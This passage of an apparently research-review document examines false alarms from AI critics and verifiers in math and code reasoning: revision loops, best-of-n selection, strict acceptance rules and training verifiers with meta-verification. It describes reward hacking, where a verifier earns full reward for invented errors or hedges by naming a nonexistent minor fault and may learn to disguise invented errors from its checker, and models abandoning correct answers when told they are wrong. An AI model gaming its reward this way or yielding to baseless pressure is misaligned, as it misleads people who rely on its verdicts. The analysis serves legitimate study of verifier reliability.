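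The paper's worked example shows how counting correct final answers can miss damage to the reasoning. The problem concerns a triangle ABC with AB = BC, and the solution gives the correct answer, 28°, from the start. In the second round, the critic reports a logical mistake. The rewritten argument it criticizes is unsound, but the critic's explanation mentions a right angle that appears nowhere in the problem and an equation that would make x negative. The corrector then writes a new argument, which the paper presents as valid. This argument claims that the angles at B and C are equal, but AB = BC makes the angles at A and C equal. It also makes the angle at A 124°, which is impossible because the angle at C would have to be 124° too. The answer is still 28°, so the solution still counts as correct. Another of the eight solutions was right after the second and third rounds and wrong after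 the fourth.

### Correct programs that fail bad tests

Revision loops for code can raise false alarms even when they run the program instead of relying on a critic's prose, because the expected outputs may be wrong. In many of these loops, a language model writes a slow, simple reference program, and the loop tests the candidate against it. If the reference has a bug, a correct candidate fails the test, which looks like hard evidence of an error, and the loop asks for a repair.

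Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ExeCRE*, try to filter out bad references before they cause this. They generate several reference programs, run them all on around a thousand random inputs and record whether each program's output matches the most common one for that input. They then estimate how reliable each program is with the Dawid–Skene model, a statistical method originally designed for annotators who disagree. The loop uses the most reliable reference and falls back to another procedure if none is reliable enough. This helps when the references fail in different ways, but if nearly all of them share a bug, their agreement is weak evidence of correctness.

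On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, GPT-5.2 received misleading feedback on already correct code in an average of 113.2 cases with a representative earlier method and 14.0 with the filter. These counts do not measure how often GPT-5.2 broke a correct program in response.

### Criticism, pressure and the pull of the draft

When accuracy falls after a round of revision, at least three things could have caused it. The critic may have made a specific false claim that the reviser accepted. Questioning alone may have led the model to abandon a correct answer. Or the earlier attempt, left in the context, may have influenced the new one. Huang and colleagues' procedure does not separate these causes, because the model sees its draft, a request to find problems and its own criticisms before it answers again.

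Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, come closest to separating criticism from pressure. Their questions ask about cause and effect in short scenarios where the obvious correlation suggests the wrong answer. In an early test, they asked each of six models "Are you sure?" about 20 questions it had answered correctly. GPT-5.2 changed 4 of its 20 answers, GPT-4 Turbo changed 1, and the other four models changed none. With so few cases, GPT-5.2's true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. The same table gives flip rates of 0.5% and 8% for a more detailed critique, neither of which is possible with 20 cases.

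A later experiment varied what GPT-4 Turbo read before it answered again. Each of the six conditions used 170 questions the model had first answered wrongly and 49 it had answered correctly. In some conditions, GPT-4o wrote a critique after seeing the scenario and the reasoning but not the correct answer. The last column applies the one-round formula with a starting accuracy of 87.5%, which was GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on the benchmark.

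| What GPT-4 Turbo read before answering again | Wrong answers repaired | Correct answers spoiled | Accuracy after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 53.5% | 6.1% | 89% |
| A statement that its answer was incorrect | 81.8% | 30.6% | 71% |
| A critique of its causal reasoning | 55.9% | 0.0% | 94% |
| A similar critique with no causal terms | 34.5% | 0.0% | 92% |
| The causal critique plus the statement that it was incorrect | 84.7% | 10.2% | 89% |
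| A critique based on the benchmark's own explanation plus the same statement | 89.4% | 6.1% | 93% |

GPT-4 Turbo abandoned the most correct answers, 15 of 49, when it was told only that it was wrong. It abandoned fewer when a critique came with that verdict, perhaps because it then had a specific claim to check. Without the verdict, neither critique led it to abandon a correct answer, although 0 out of 49 is compatible with a true rate of up to 7%. At that rate, the causal critique would raise the 87.5% solver's accuracy to only about 88%, a much smaller gain.

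Critiques of correct answers may have raised no objections, and a flip rate does not measure how many did, so the zeros do not establish that models resist false criticisms. To measure b, the chance that a false alarm spoils an answer, researchers would have to count only the critiques that made a false claim.

GPT-5.2's results in the later experiment look similar but are less reliable than GPT-4 Turbo's. GPT-5.2 changed 30.0% of correct answers to wrong ones when told it was wrong, and none under "Are you sure?" or either critique alone. But it had failed about 1,350 of the 1,360 scenarios in that run, up from 50 two months earlier with the same prompt. That left only about ten correct answers, so the 49 or so correct cases in each condition cannot all have come from the run. Chang and Geng warn that the model behind the interface may have changed and advise against comparing the two runs.

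The draft's influence can be isolated by comparing revision with the earlier answer in view to answering afresh. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, testing five models ten times each. One task, MalAlgoQA, shows a math problem with a chosen answer and asks which of four explanations fits that answer. For four of the models, accuracy after revision did not differ significantly from accuracy on a fresh attempt. The fifth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did worse when revising, with 80.9% against 82.9%.

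On a second task, the models rated movie reviews from 1 to 10. For all five, squared error against the true rating was 8% to 29% higher when they revised a rating than when they rated the review again from scratch. Part of the harm came from the wording of the prompt, which asked the model to agree or disagree with an earlier rating and described that rating as another annotator's. When a neutral prompt told the models to revise only if they found a specific error, they changed far fewer ratings and lost less accuracy, but they still lost some.

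Tao and colleagues conclude that a model cannot improve its own answer without new information, and they state that no revision significantly beat a fresh attempt. But their results include an exception. On questions about the order of events, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54.8% after revision and 53.0% on a fresh attempt, a significant difference. Human annotators under the same protocol also improved, from 83% to 88% on MalAlgoQA. Someone who looks again can catch a mistake without new information because they have done more work on the problem. These models gained little from a second look, but the results don't show that such gains are impossible.

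In another test, the researchers told each model whether its first answer was right, without revealing the correct answer. The models then kept between 97% and 99.9% of their correct answers. Because the verdicts came from an answer key, these figures don't measure how often models keep correct answers when they critique themselves. But they do show that when the verdict is right, seeing a draft and being asked to reconsider it rarely makes a model abandon a correct answer. The test also shows why models rarely fix wrong answers. When told that an answer was wrong, Llama-3.1-405B found the right one 16.8% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 41.3%, compared with 33.3% for a random pick among the remaining three options.

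The draft's influence is much larger when the draft is wrong. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven reasoning models on hard problems, with no earlier attempt in view and then with one or two wrong solutions. The prompt told the models to check each draft first. On 10 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American math competition, one wrong draft cut GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 51.9% to 17.5%, while GPT-5's barely changed, from 88.8% to 88.1%. In the Game of 24, where researchers can compare the structure of two solutions exactly, attempts made with a wrong draft in view resembled that draft more closely than attempts made without it.

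Even when the draft was labeled as wrong, the models did worse than without a draft on most tasks, and their attempts on the Game of 24 still resembled the draft. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy stayed far below that of a fresh attempt even in runs where it had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. The two Nemotron models recovered in such runs and sometimes did better than without a draft, but these runs are a favorable sample because they exclude every case in which the model missed the error.

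These tests use only wrong drafts, so the drop they measure is not a harmful flip rate. When the draft is right, the same pull probably protects it, and Cheng and colleagues found that correct drafts generally helped. But if a false alarm turns a right answer into a wrong one, the flip could be hard to reverse, because the wrong answer becomes the next draft and pulls the next attempt toward it. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy declined over successive rounds of refinement, while a majority vote over independent attempts improved steadily. The experiment did not show how much of the decline began with correct drafts.

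An experiment that told the three causes apart would start from solutions that experts have confirmed to be correct and ask for a second answer under several conditions:

- without the draft
- with the draft and a neutral request to answer again
- with the draft and "Are you sure?"
- with the draft and a bare statement that it is wrong
- with the draft and a specific criticism known to be false, but no verdict

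The difference between the first two conditions would measure how much the draft influences the model, and the next two would add the effect of doubting the answer and then of calling it wrong outright. Comparing the last condition with the neutral request would measure the effect of the false criticism alone. Running the last condition twice, once with an invented error and once with a needless demand for rigor, would also show whether the two kinds of false alarm are equally dangerous.

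## Best-of-n selection with an over-critical verifier

In best-of-n selection, a false alarm removes only one of n candidates, and it does no harm if another correct candidate survives. A missed error is worse, because the flawed candidate may become the final answer. Given enough candidates, a strict critic can therefore beat a lenient one. The same strictness would lower a good solver's accuracy in a revision loop, where the solver has only one solution and a false alarm could lead it to abandon a correct answer.

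### How many candidates strictness needs

Suppose each candidate is correct with probability p = 30% and the critic judges every candidate independently. The system picks one accepted candidate at random, and a round with no accepted candidate counts as a failure. For a critic with hit rate H and false alarm rate F, the probability that a given candidate is both correct and accepted is a = p(1 − F). The probability that the critic accepts it at all is s = a + (1 − p)(1 − H). An accepted candidate is correct with probability a/s, and the critic accepts at least one of n with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. The pick is therefore correct with probability

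(a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)ⁿ]

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) studies how to divide computation between writing candidates and checking them, and bases its success formula on the same two quantities, a and s.

The middle setting in the signal-detection example has an 80% hit rate and a 20% false alarm rate. The share of candidates that are both correct and accepted is a = 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Accepted flawed candidates add 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so s = 0.38 and a/s = 63%, the share of accepted candidates that are correct. With two candidates, the critic accepts at least one with probability 1 − 0.62² = 62%, and selection returns a correct candidate 39% of the time. With eight candidates, the critic accepts at least one 98% of the time, and selection returns a correct candidate 62% of the time.

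The strict setting has a 95% hit rate and a 48.5% false alarm rate. The probability that a candidate is both correct and accepted is a = 0.3 × 0.515 = 0.155. Flawed candidates add only 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 to the acceptance rate, so s = 0.19 and a/s = 82% of accepted candidates are correct. With two candidates, the critic accepts at least one only 34% of the time and makes a correct pick 28% of the time. With eight, it accepts at least one 81% of the time and makes a correct pick 66% of the time.

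| Candidates | Lenient (52% / 5%) | Middle (80% / 20%) | Strict (95% / 48.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 24% | 15% |
| 2 | 39% | 39% | 28% |
| 4 | 45% | 54% | 46% |
| 8 | 46% | 62% | 66% |
| 16 | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| 32 | 46% | 63% | 81% |

All three critics have the same discriminability, and the best setting gets stricter as the number of candidates grows. With two candidates, the strict critic does worse than submitting the first candidate unchecked, which would succeed 30% of the time. The strict critic overtakes the middle one at seven candidates. Much of its shortfall with few candidates comes from counting a round as a failure when the critic rejects every candidate. If the system submitted a random candidate in those rounds, the strict critic would succeed 40% of the time with two candidates, against 43% for the middle one.

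With many candidates only a/s matters, and in terms of odds it has a simple form:

odds that the pick is correct = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − F) / (1 − H)]

The last factor is about 2 for the lenient critic, 4 for the middle one and 10 for the strict one. The strict critic rejects almost half of the correct candidates, but it is ten times as likely to accept a correct candidate as a flawed one. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) examines the limiting case, in which a solver keeps writing solutions until the verifier accepts one, and uses it to define "verifier gain", the improvement that filtering can bring. In this limit, the 30% solver reaches 63% with the middle critic and 82% with the strict one.

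The first factor in the odds is small on hard problems, so an accepted candidate is often wrong. If only 3% of candidates are correct, an accepted candidate is correct 11% of the time with the middle critic and 24% with the strict one, however many candidates the solver writes. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found this pattern when human experts rechecked solutions that a verifier had accepted. The more attempts the solver had needed before one passed, the more often the accepted solution was wrong. Language-model judges underestimated how often this happened.

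*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured how verdict errors affect selection by randomly flipping some of a perfect verifier's verdicts. The solver was a small model that answered GSM8K questions correctly 20.9% of the time. With 32 answers per question and no flipped verdicts, selection reached 77.2% accuracy, the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the 32. Accuracy fell to 53.1% with 10% of verdicts flipped, 28.7% with 30% flipped, and 21.1% with half flipped, about the same as without selection.

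If every question is equally hard, the formula above predicts 70% for the 10% case, so the real loss was much larger than predicted. Unequal difficulty probably explains the gap. If a question has one right answer among 32, a verifier that accepts a tenth of wrong answers will accept about three, which then compete with the right one. False alarms caused little of the loss, since a verifier whose only fault was rejecting 10% of right answers would fail on a tenth of the questions with a single right answer and far fewer of the others.

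### When every correct candidate fails together

The calculation assumes that false alarms on different candidates are independent. If F is 48.5% and three of the eight candidates are correct, the strict critic then rejects all three only 11% of the time. But a critic may object to something that all the correct candidates share, because it misreads the problem statement or rejects a convention that every natural proof uses. The verifier in *AdvancedMathBench* that would not accept closed intervals as a starting point for the Borel sets would presumably reject every proof that began that way.

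In the extreme case, the critic rejects every correct candidate on a share F of problems and none on the rest. The average false alarm rate is the same as before, but more sampling no longer helps on the affected problems. The strict critic's success with eight candidates drops from 66% to 44%, and no number of candidates can lift it above 46%. The middle critic drops from 62% to 54% and can't exceed 55%, but the strict critic doesn't overtake it at any number of candidates.

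More candidates also make the failures worse. On a problem where the strict critic rejects every correct candidate, anything it accepts is wrong. It accepts at least one flawed solution 25% of the time with eight candidates and 68% of the time with 32. The user then gets a wrong answer that has passed a strict check instead of an empty result, which would at least have warned them.

Real critics fall somewhere between the two cases, and where they fall matters a great deal. The model in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* lets the pass rate of wrong candidates vary from task to task but gives correct candidates the same pass rate on every task, so it leaves out the risk that a task's correct candidates fail together. Benchmarks with several graded proofs of the same problem could show how often this happens, by counting the problems where a critic rejects every correct proof. With a strict critic,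 one could also ask the solver for different proof routes instead of more samples of the same one. This would help if the critic objects to a particular route, but not if it misreads the problem.

### Judge scores against tournaments

A selector can rank candidates instead of accepting or rejecting each one. Mahdavi and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. In the first, a judge model scores each proof separately many times, and the proof with the highest average wins. In the second, the model compares two proofs at a time and chooses the better one. A full tournament compares every pair, which takes 28 comparisons for 8 proofs and 120 for 16, and selects the proof with the most wins.

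Uniform strictness does much less harm when a judge ranks proofs, because it lowers their scores without changing their order. It still does damage when scores reach zero, and a judge as harsh as GPT-OSS-120B was under the strict olympiad prompt will give many candidates that same score.

The comparison used 60 problems with 8 proofs each by OpenAI's o4-mini and 29 problems with 16 proofs each by o3. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B selected the proofs, and the scoring method used 32 judgments per proof. The researchers averaged eight runs because the results varied a lot. The better method depended on the model and the problem set, which may explain why two earlier studies reached opposite conclusions. Scoring from 0 to 7 had no consistent advantage over a yes-or-no verdict, although it was better at finding the least bad proof when all were wrong. Adding a reference proof or a marking scheme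 did not help, and Qwen3-235B did worse with both.

The smaller set cannot support fine distinctions because it has only 29 problems, each worth 3.4 percentage points, and only 14 of them have a correct proof among the 16. Even a perfect selector would therefore find a correct proof for only 48% of the problems.

The number of judgments per proof had a clearer effect. Selection improved up to about 20 to 32 judgments, then levelled off. Averaging repeated judgments removes the randomness of a single verdict, and the average approaches the rate at which the judge accepts that proof. If the judge accepts a flawed proof more often than a correct one, more runs only make the wrong ranking more certain. Pooling scores from different models rarely beat the best single judge.

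Scoring many candidates takes many model calls, so Mahdavi and colleagues combined scoring with a knockout tournament. The tournament eliminates one proof per comparison, and the judge then scores the survivors. Cutting 256 proofs to 16 and scoring each survivor 32 times takes about 750 calls, compared with 8,192 for scoring all 256. On the second problem of the 2025 USA olympiad, which GPT-OSS-120B can barely solve, the combined method selected a correct proof in half of the runs, while a tournament without the extra computation never did. This result covers only one problem, chosen because it was borderline, and the researchers call the experiment preliminary.

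They also found that repeated verdicts may not expose a bad proof. GPT-5 judged 48 proofs that GPT-OSS-120B wrote for the two hardest problems they tried from the same olympiad. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven. Taking a majority vote over five verdicts did not fix this, and neither did adding a reference solution to the prompt. A selector that submits any proof the verifier accepts would have submitted wrong proofs.

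### Rejecting a proof on any reported error

A majority vote helps little when most runs miss the error. Suppose a critic notices a certain flaw in 40% of its runs. A majority of five independent runs catches it only 32% of the time, but at least one of the five reports it 92% of the time. Huang and colleagues developed pessimistic verification, which counts an error if any run reports it. They found that adding more runs to a majority vote left performance almost unchanged.

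Requiring a proof to pass every check makes a correct proof more likely to be rejected. If each check has a false alarm rate F and the checks are independent, a correct proof passes all k of them with probability (1 − F)ᵏ.

| False alarm rate per check | Passes 5 checks | Passes 16 checks | Passes 64 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% | 77% | 44% | 4% |

DeepSeekMath-V2, a model trained to write and verify proofs, checks each candidate proof 64 times during its search. If a proof had to pass all 64 checks, even a critic with a 1% false alarm rate, lower than almost any in the benchmarks above, would reject about half of all correct proofs.

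*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* notes that repeated checks of the same proof are not independent. If the 5% rate arises because the critic always objects to one correct proof in twenty and never to the others, 95% of correct proofs pass any number of checks. Similarly, a flaw that the critic cannot detect passes 64 checks as easily as one. At a given average rate, independent checks would reject the most correct proofs but also catch the most errors.

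Huang and colleagues tested three versions. The simple version repeatedly checks the whole proof. The vertical version checks the proof once in small chunks, with the whole text in view. The progressive version checks the whole proof, then halves, then quarters. It did best, and the group read its rejections by hand. Because a bad proof often fails an early check, the progressive version avoids most of the computation needed for the detailed checks.

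On 300 solutions from IMO-GradingBench, GPT-5-mini accepted 92.3% of the correct proofs in a single check and 85.7% with three progressive rounds, so its false alarm rate rose from 7.7% to 14.3%. Its hit rate rose from about 68% to 84%, and its F1 from 0.78 to 0.85. By the equal-variance formulas, the criterion fell from about 0.49 to 0.03 while d′ rose only from about 1.9 to 2.1, so most of the gain came from a better-placed threshold. The rise in false alarms is also overstated, because the hand review of such rejections found errors in the labels.

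Checking the whole proof twelve times brought GPT-5-mini to 0.87, slightly higher than the progressive version, but used five times as many tokens. For the small Qwen3-30B, the progressive version raised the score from 0.52 to 0.79. Weaker models generally gained more but also had more correct proofs rejected. The method works well when the critic misses many errors and seldom invents one. If the critic often invents errors, each extra check gives it another chance to do so. Nie and colleagues found that rejecting a solution when any of 16 verdicts was negative discarded more than 10% of valid Putnam solutions with both models they tried.

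Huang and colleagues also put the method inside a solver that rewrites its proof until the verifier accepts it. By the researchers' own hand grading, Gemini 3 Pro Preview earned 13 of 42 points on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with no verifier, 17 with twelve repeated checks and 22 with progressive checks. The score on problem 5 fell from 6 to 4 with either verifier. On another set of competition problems, they saw the loop turn correct solutions into wrong ones. Six problems, attempted once with each method, are too few to tell whether stricter checking caused either change.

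### An olympiad pipeline that demands five clean passes

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) combines revision with a strict acceptance rule. A model writes a solution, then reviews and improves it with a fresh reasoning budget. A verifier, which is the same model with a different prompt, checks the result step by step and writes a "bug report". The solver revises the solution, and the cycle repeats. The system accepts a solution only if it passes the verifier five times, and abandons it if the verifier keeps finding critical errors or major gaps. It restarts from scratch as often as needed.

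The verifier must classify each issue as a *critical error* or a *justification gap*. A critical error, such as a false sum or the claim that A > B and C > D imply A − C > B − D, breaks the logic of the proof. The verifier then skips the steps that depend on the error but still checks any independent parts. A justification gap is a step whose conclusion may be true but whose argument is incomplete. Here the verifier assumes the conclusion and checks the rest. It therefore labels a needless demand for rigor as a gap, and the demand doesn't make the verifier reject every later step.

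The verifier uses the strict olympiad prompt that Mahdavi and colleagues later tested. The high false alarm rates they found do not carry over to the models Huang and Yang used, but they show that the prompt can produce many false alarms.

Huang and Yang describe their verifier as quite reliable but say they have no quantitative results on its effectiveness. From long use, they report that it seldom misses critical errors and that a few more runs would probably catch one it had missed. They say that not every error it calls critical is critical, but almost all of them call for some revision. It also reports gaps that are "only slightly beyond trivial statements" and that mathematicians would not count as gaps. These resemble the needless demands for rigor that researchers counted in other critics, but Huang and Yang give no count, so their frequency here is unknown.

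The pipeline has two defenses against such alarms. An optional step reviews the bug report and deletes issues that are not real. The solver may also disagree with an item, and the prompt then encourages it to rewrite the passage to prevent the misunderstanding, which is safer than asking it for a new answer. The harm depends on how well the solver can recognize a false alarm, and Huang and Yang did not test that separately either.

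The pipeline solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. MathArena, a group that tests models on recent competitions, had earlier let each model pick the best of its own 32 solutions per problem, and the chosen solutions earned 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% of the points respectively. MathArena also ran the pipeline's public code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 university competition, where it scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the model alone.

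These gains may not come from the acceptance rule alone, because the pipeline also adds reasoning time, revision and restarts, and Huang and Yang did not run it with a more lenient rule or without the review of the bug report. Restarts probably hide much of the harm from strictness. If the verifier raised a false alarm on 30% of checks of a correct proof, the proof would pass five independent checks only 17% of the time, but it would have an 84% chance of passing all five in at least one of ten attempts. A flawed proof that passes each check 30% of the time would have about a 2% chance. The false alarms would then mostly add computation, as long as revisions did not spoil the proof along the way.

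### Acceptance rules compared in 2026

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), on training the Nemotron models to write olympiad proofs, makes this reasoning explicit and measures two acceptance rules. The search for a proof stops when the verifier accepts one, so accepting a wrong proof is final. Rejecting a correct one "only delays", because the proof keeps its high average score, remains a leading candidate for refinement and can still be submitted as a fallback. The system therefore has two versions of the model each judge a proof eight times, and accepts the proof only if all sixteen judgments are favorable.

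An independent jury graded the proofs, and a proof counted as correct only with the full 7 points. The unanimous rule accepted 23 correct proofs and 2 incorrect ones, about 1% of all the incorrect proofs. Accepting proofs with 14 of 16 approvals raised that share to 17% and let in one more incorrect proof for each additional correct one. The published rates imply about 180 incorrect proofs in the set, so the relaxed rule would have added roughly 28 of each kind, and about 63% of accepted proofs would have been correct instead of 92%. By the same estimate, the unanimous rule would have rejected more than half of the correct proofs.

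Adding a second judge that was strict about different mistakes improved the panel, but adding more judgments did not always help. One of the two versions alone accepted eight incorrect proofs, and the other's judgments removed six of them. A third, more permissive version would have removed only two of the eight. With it added, the full panel lost two correct proofs and caught no more incorrect ones.

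A rule that requires unanimous approval can also reject everything without anyone noticing. Xu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *Viva La Vida*, ran a proof-writing system on an open problem about how much erased communication an error-correcting protocol can survive. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all had to approve a proof, and the system recorded a failed call or an unreadable reply as a rejection. In 10 of the 12 verification rounds, the Claude verifier returned an error or nothing readable, so no proof could have passed in those rounds. In the logs, these rounds looked exactly like unanimous rejections. None of the twelve proofs is known to have been correct, so the failures may have done no harm.

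The panel did stop some apparent errors. In three rounds Gemini approved a proof that GPT rejected, and each proof was presented as settling the open problem. No expert checked the three, but a system with Gemini as its only verifier would have announced a solution three times. Xu and colleagues recommend recording a failed call separately from a rejection and alerting the operator. They also point out that blocking the three proofs did not require a unanimous-approval rule. A two-out-of-three majority rule would have blocked them too, and could still have accepted a correct proof with one verifier not working.

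## Training and cross-checking critics so that reported errors are real

An acceptance rule, such as requiring all sixteen judgments to accept a proof, uses only the critic's verdicts, so it rejects a proof whether the objection is sound or invented. Other methods check the objection itself, either during training, so that the critic learns to report only real errors, or afterwards, so that an invented error doesn't lead to a rejection.

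### A reward that pays for invented errors

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier for competition proofs by reinforcement learning. Mathematicians first scored a set of model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or omitted details) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier reads a proof, summarizes the problems it finds and gives its own score s′. If the experts' score is s, the verifier earns

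1 − |s′ − s|

as long as its answer has the required format.

Suppose the solver in the notebook problem makes a subtraction error in step 4 and gets n = 8, so the solution deserves a 0. One critique points out the error. Another misses it and objects to the equation p = n − 12 in step 2, which step 2 doesn't contain. Both score the solution 0, so both earn the full reward. Shao and colleagues found this flaw in their first training scheme, and it affects only flawed proofs. On a correct proof, the reward already discourages false alarms, because a verifier that invents a fatal error and scores the proof 0 earns nothing.

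The invented reason does its damage in a revision loop, where the reviser would rewrite step 2 and leave step 4 alone.

The formula also gives an unsure verifier a reason to report a minor fault. If the verifier puts the chance of an expert score of 1 at 45%, of 0 at 45% and of 0.5 at 10%, answering 0.5 earns 0.55 on average, while answering 0 or 1 earns 0.50. A score of 0.5 implies a minor error or omission, so the verifier has an incentive to name one even if it has found none.

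### Paying for the reasons as well

To fix this, the researchers added a second check called *meta-verification*. Experts rated a set of the verifier's critiques as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the researchers trained a meta-verifier to reproduce those ratings. The meta-verifier reads the problem, the proof and the critique, then checks whether the proof really contains what the critique attributes to it, whether each reported defect exists, and whether the critique's score for the proof fits the defects. A critique gets 0 if all its reported defects are unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. Under the rubric, a critique that reports no defects counts as reasonable even when the proof is plainly wrong, so the rating penalizes false alarms but not missed errors.

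The verifier's new reward is the score reward multiplied by this rating. The table compares the old and new rewards, assuming the meta-verifier applies the rubric correctly.

| Experts' score | What the verifier reports | Score reward | Rating of the critique | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The real error, score 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Only an invented error, score 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | The real error and an invented one, score 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
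| 0 | No error, score 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | No error, score 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | An invented minor error, score 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | An invented fatal error, score 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The verifier no longer gets any reward for a correct score backed by an invented reason. It also no longer gets half credit for inventing a minor error in a correct proof, so hedging with a score of 0.5 brings much less reward unless it can identify a real minor error.

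Meta-verification does less to prevent needless demands for rigor. Under the verifier's rubric, a solution loses half a point for omitted details and must prove any result it cites from a paper. Many gaps that a human grader would let pass are therefore real defects under these rules, and the meta-verifier should approve objections to them.

With the new reward, the average rating of the critiques on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's accuracy in predicting the experts' scores stayed the same. Each imperfect critique loses half a point or a whole point, so the share of imperfect critiques fell from 15–30% to 4–8%. Some of these critiques contain no false alarm, because the rubric also takes off half a point for inaccurate wording or a score that doesn't fit the defects.

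These ratings come from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had just been trained to get high ratings from it. The verifier could have raised its rating by inventing fewer errors or by describing invented errors in ways that the meta-verifier fails to catch. Expert ratings of critiques from before and after the change would show which happened, but Shao and colleagues report none. The verifier's score accuracy did not change, which suggests that it did not become much less likely to reject correct proofs. If it had, its accuracy would have risen unless it also missed more errors. Most of the gain is probably in the reasons it gives for rejecting flawed proofs.

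The researchers then used the verifier to train a proof writer that also grades its own work. The proof accounts for 0.76 of the reward and the self-assessment for 0.24. The self-assessment earns full credit only if its score matches the verifier's and the defects it lists are real. A writer that produces a correct proof and then invents a fatal error in it gets 0.76 instead of 1. If the proof does have a fatal error, the writer gets 0.24 for reporting it and nothing for claiming that the proof is correct.

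### Automatic labels and 64 clean checks

As the proof writer improved, its errors became subtler and experts needed longer to label its proofs. Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with a procedure built on meta-verification:

1. The verifier analyzes each proof n times.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a problem m times, and the analysis stands if a majority of these checks confirm it.
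3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score stand, the proof gets that score as its label. If no reported problem stands, the label is 1. In all other cases the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

If k is 2 or more, a false alarm produces a wrong label only when several analyses raise it and the meta-verifier confirms them. The procedure fully replaced human labeling in the last two rounds of training. The researchers report good agreement with experts in quality checks but give no figure.

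The finished model searches for proofs in a similar way. It writes 64 proofs of a problem and analyzes each one 64 times. In each round, it takes the 64 proofs with the best average scores and pairs each with eight of its analyses, preferring those that report a flaw. It then writes a new proof from each pair, for a total of 512 per round. Analyzing each of these 64 times would take 32,768 more runs. The search stops when a proof passes all 64 analyses, or after 16 rounds.

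Even if this test rejects many correct proofs, the search needs only one correct proof to pass. Experts judged its best proofs correct on five of the six IMO 2025 problems and 11 of the 12 Putnam 2024 problems. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks.

These successes don't show how often the verifier rejects a correct proof, because the search keeps whichever candidate the verifier accepts. The proof writer was also trained on this verifier's scores, with a prompt that asks for exceptionally comprehensive solutions. The writer has probably learned to answer likely objections in advance, so the verifier may raise more false alarms about proofs by people or other models.

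### Proposing errors and ruling on them

Nie and colleagues start from the situation of a mathematician who has to read every solution that the critic lets through. Their system, OSVerify, aims to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while rejecting at most a fixed share τ of the valid ones. This means finding the highest hit rate H at which the false alarm rate F does not exceed τ. If a share p of the solutions is valid, the number that the expert reads for each valid one found is

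1 + (1 − p)(1 − H) / [p(1 − F)]

Suppose 5% of the solutions are valid. Without a critic, the expert reads an average of 20 solutions for each valid one. In the main test, three versions of the critic reached hit rates of 38.4%, 70.4% and 89.6%. With a false alarm rate of 5%, they would reduce the 20 solutions to 13.3, 6.9 and 3.1, respectively.

Minimizing the expert's review work alone would favor an overly strict critic. For example, a critic that rejects 99% of invalid solutions and half of the valid ones lowers the number to 1.4, but the expert never sees half of the discoveries. The cap on F rules out such a critic.

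OSVerify has two stages. In the first, a *proposer* looks for as many candidate errors as it can. It examines the whole solution, splits it into two parts, splits those again, and searches each part with the full text still in view. If a proof depends on an unjustified step, the prompt instructs the proposer to err toward flagging it, because the next stage will check. In the second stage, a *validator* classifies each proposed error separately as not real, minor or substantial. It must restate the exact claim being challenged and, if the objection relies on a counterexample, confirm that the example meets every assumption. Its prompt states that a wrong rejection is worse than a missed error.

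A validator that follows this prompt would rule that the invented mistake and the misreading are not real errors and that the demand for a cited rule is minor at most, so none of the three would count against the correct notebook solution.

The validator rules on each proposed error 16 times. The solution's score is the highest share of "substantial" rulings among its proposed errors, and OSVerify rejects the solution if the score reaches a threshold. One confirmed error is enough for a rejection, so each additional proposal adds another chance of a false alarm. On Hard2Verify, the proposer reported 672 errors in 200 solutions, an average of 3.4 per solution.

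OSVerify is based on the assumption that a specific proposed error is easier to judge than a whole solution. To test this, the researchers had gpt-oss-120b do both on FirstProof-Eval, a set of 94 solutions to 20 research-level problems. The AUROC was 0.68 for whole solutions and 0.90 for proposed errors. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad item gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one, and 0.5 means guessing. In the equal-variance model, these results correspond to d′ values of about 0.7 and 1.8.

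The two figures are not directly comparable, because humans labeled the solutions but another model, GPT-6 Astra, classified which proposed errors were substantial. The 0.90 figure therefore measures agreement between two models, and a false alarm raises it if both models count it as an error.

### Hit rates under a cap on false alarms

The baseline in the main comparison is voting. The model judges the whole solution 16 times, and the system rejects the solution if enough verdicts are negative. The table gives each method's hit rate when it may reject at most 5% of the valid solutions.

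| Critic | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, voting | 38.4 ± 3.9% | 69.2 ± 3.6% | 35.9 ± 2.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify | 70.4 ± 14.3% | 84.7 ± 0.6% | 58.0 ± 3.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6 ± 1.7% | 83.2 ± 0.7% | 62.3 ± 0.8% |
| gpt-5-mini, voting | 58.1 ± 4.4% | 82.9 ± 1.2% | 42.6 ± 1.8% |
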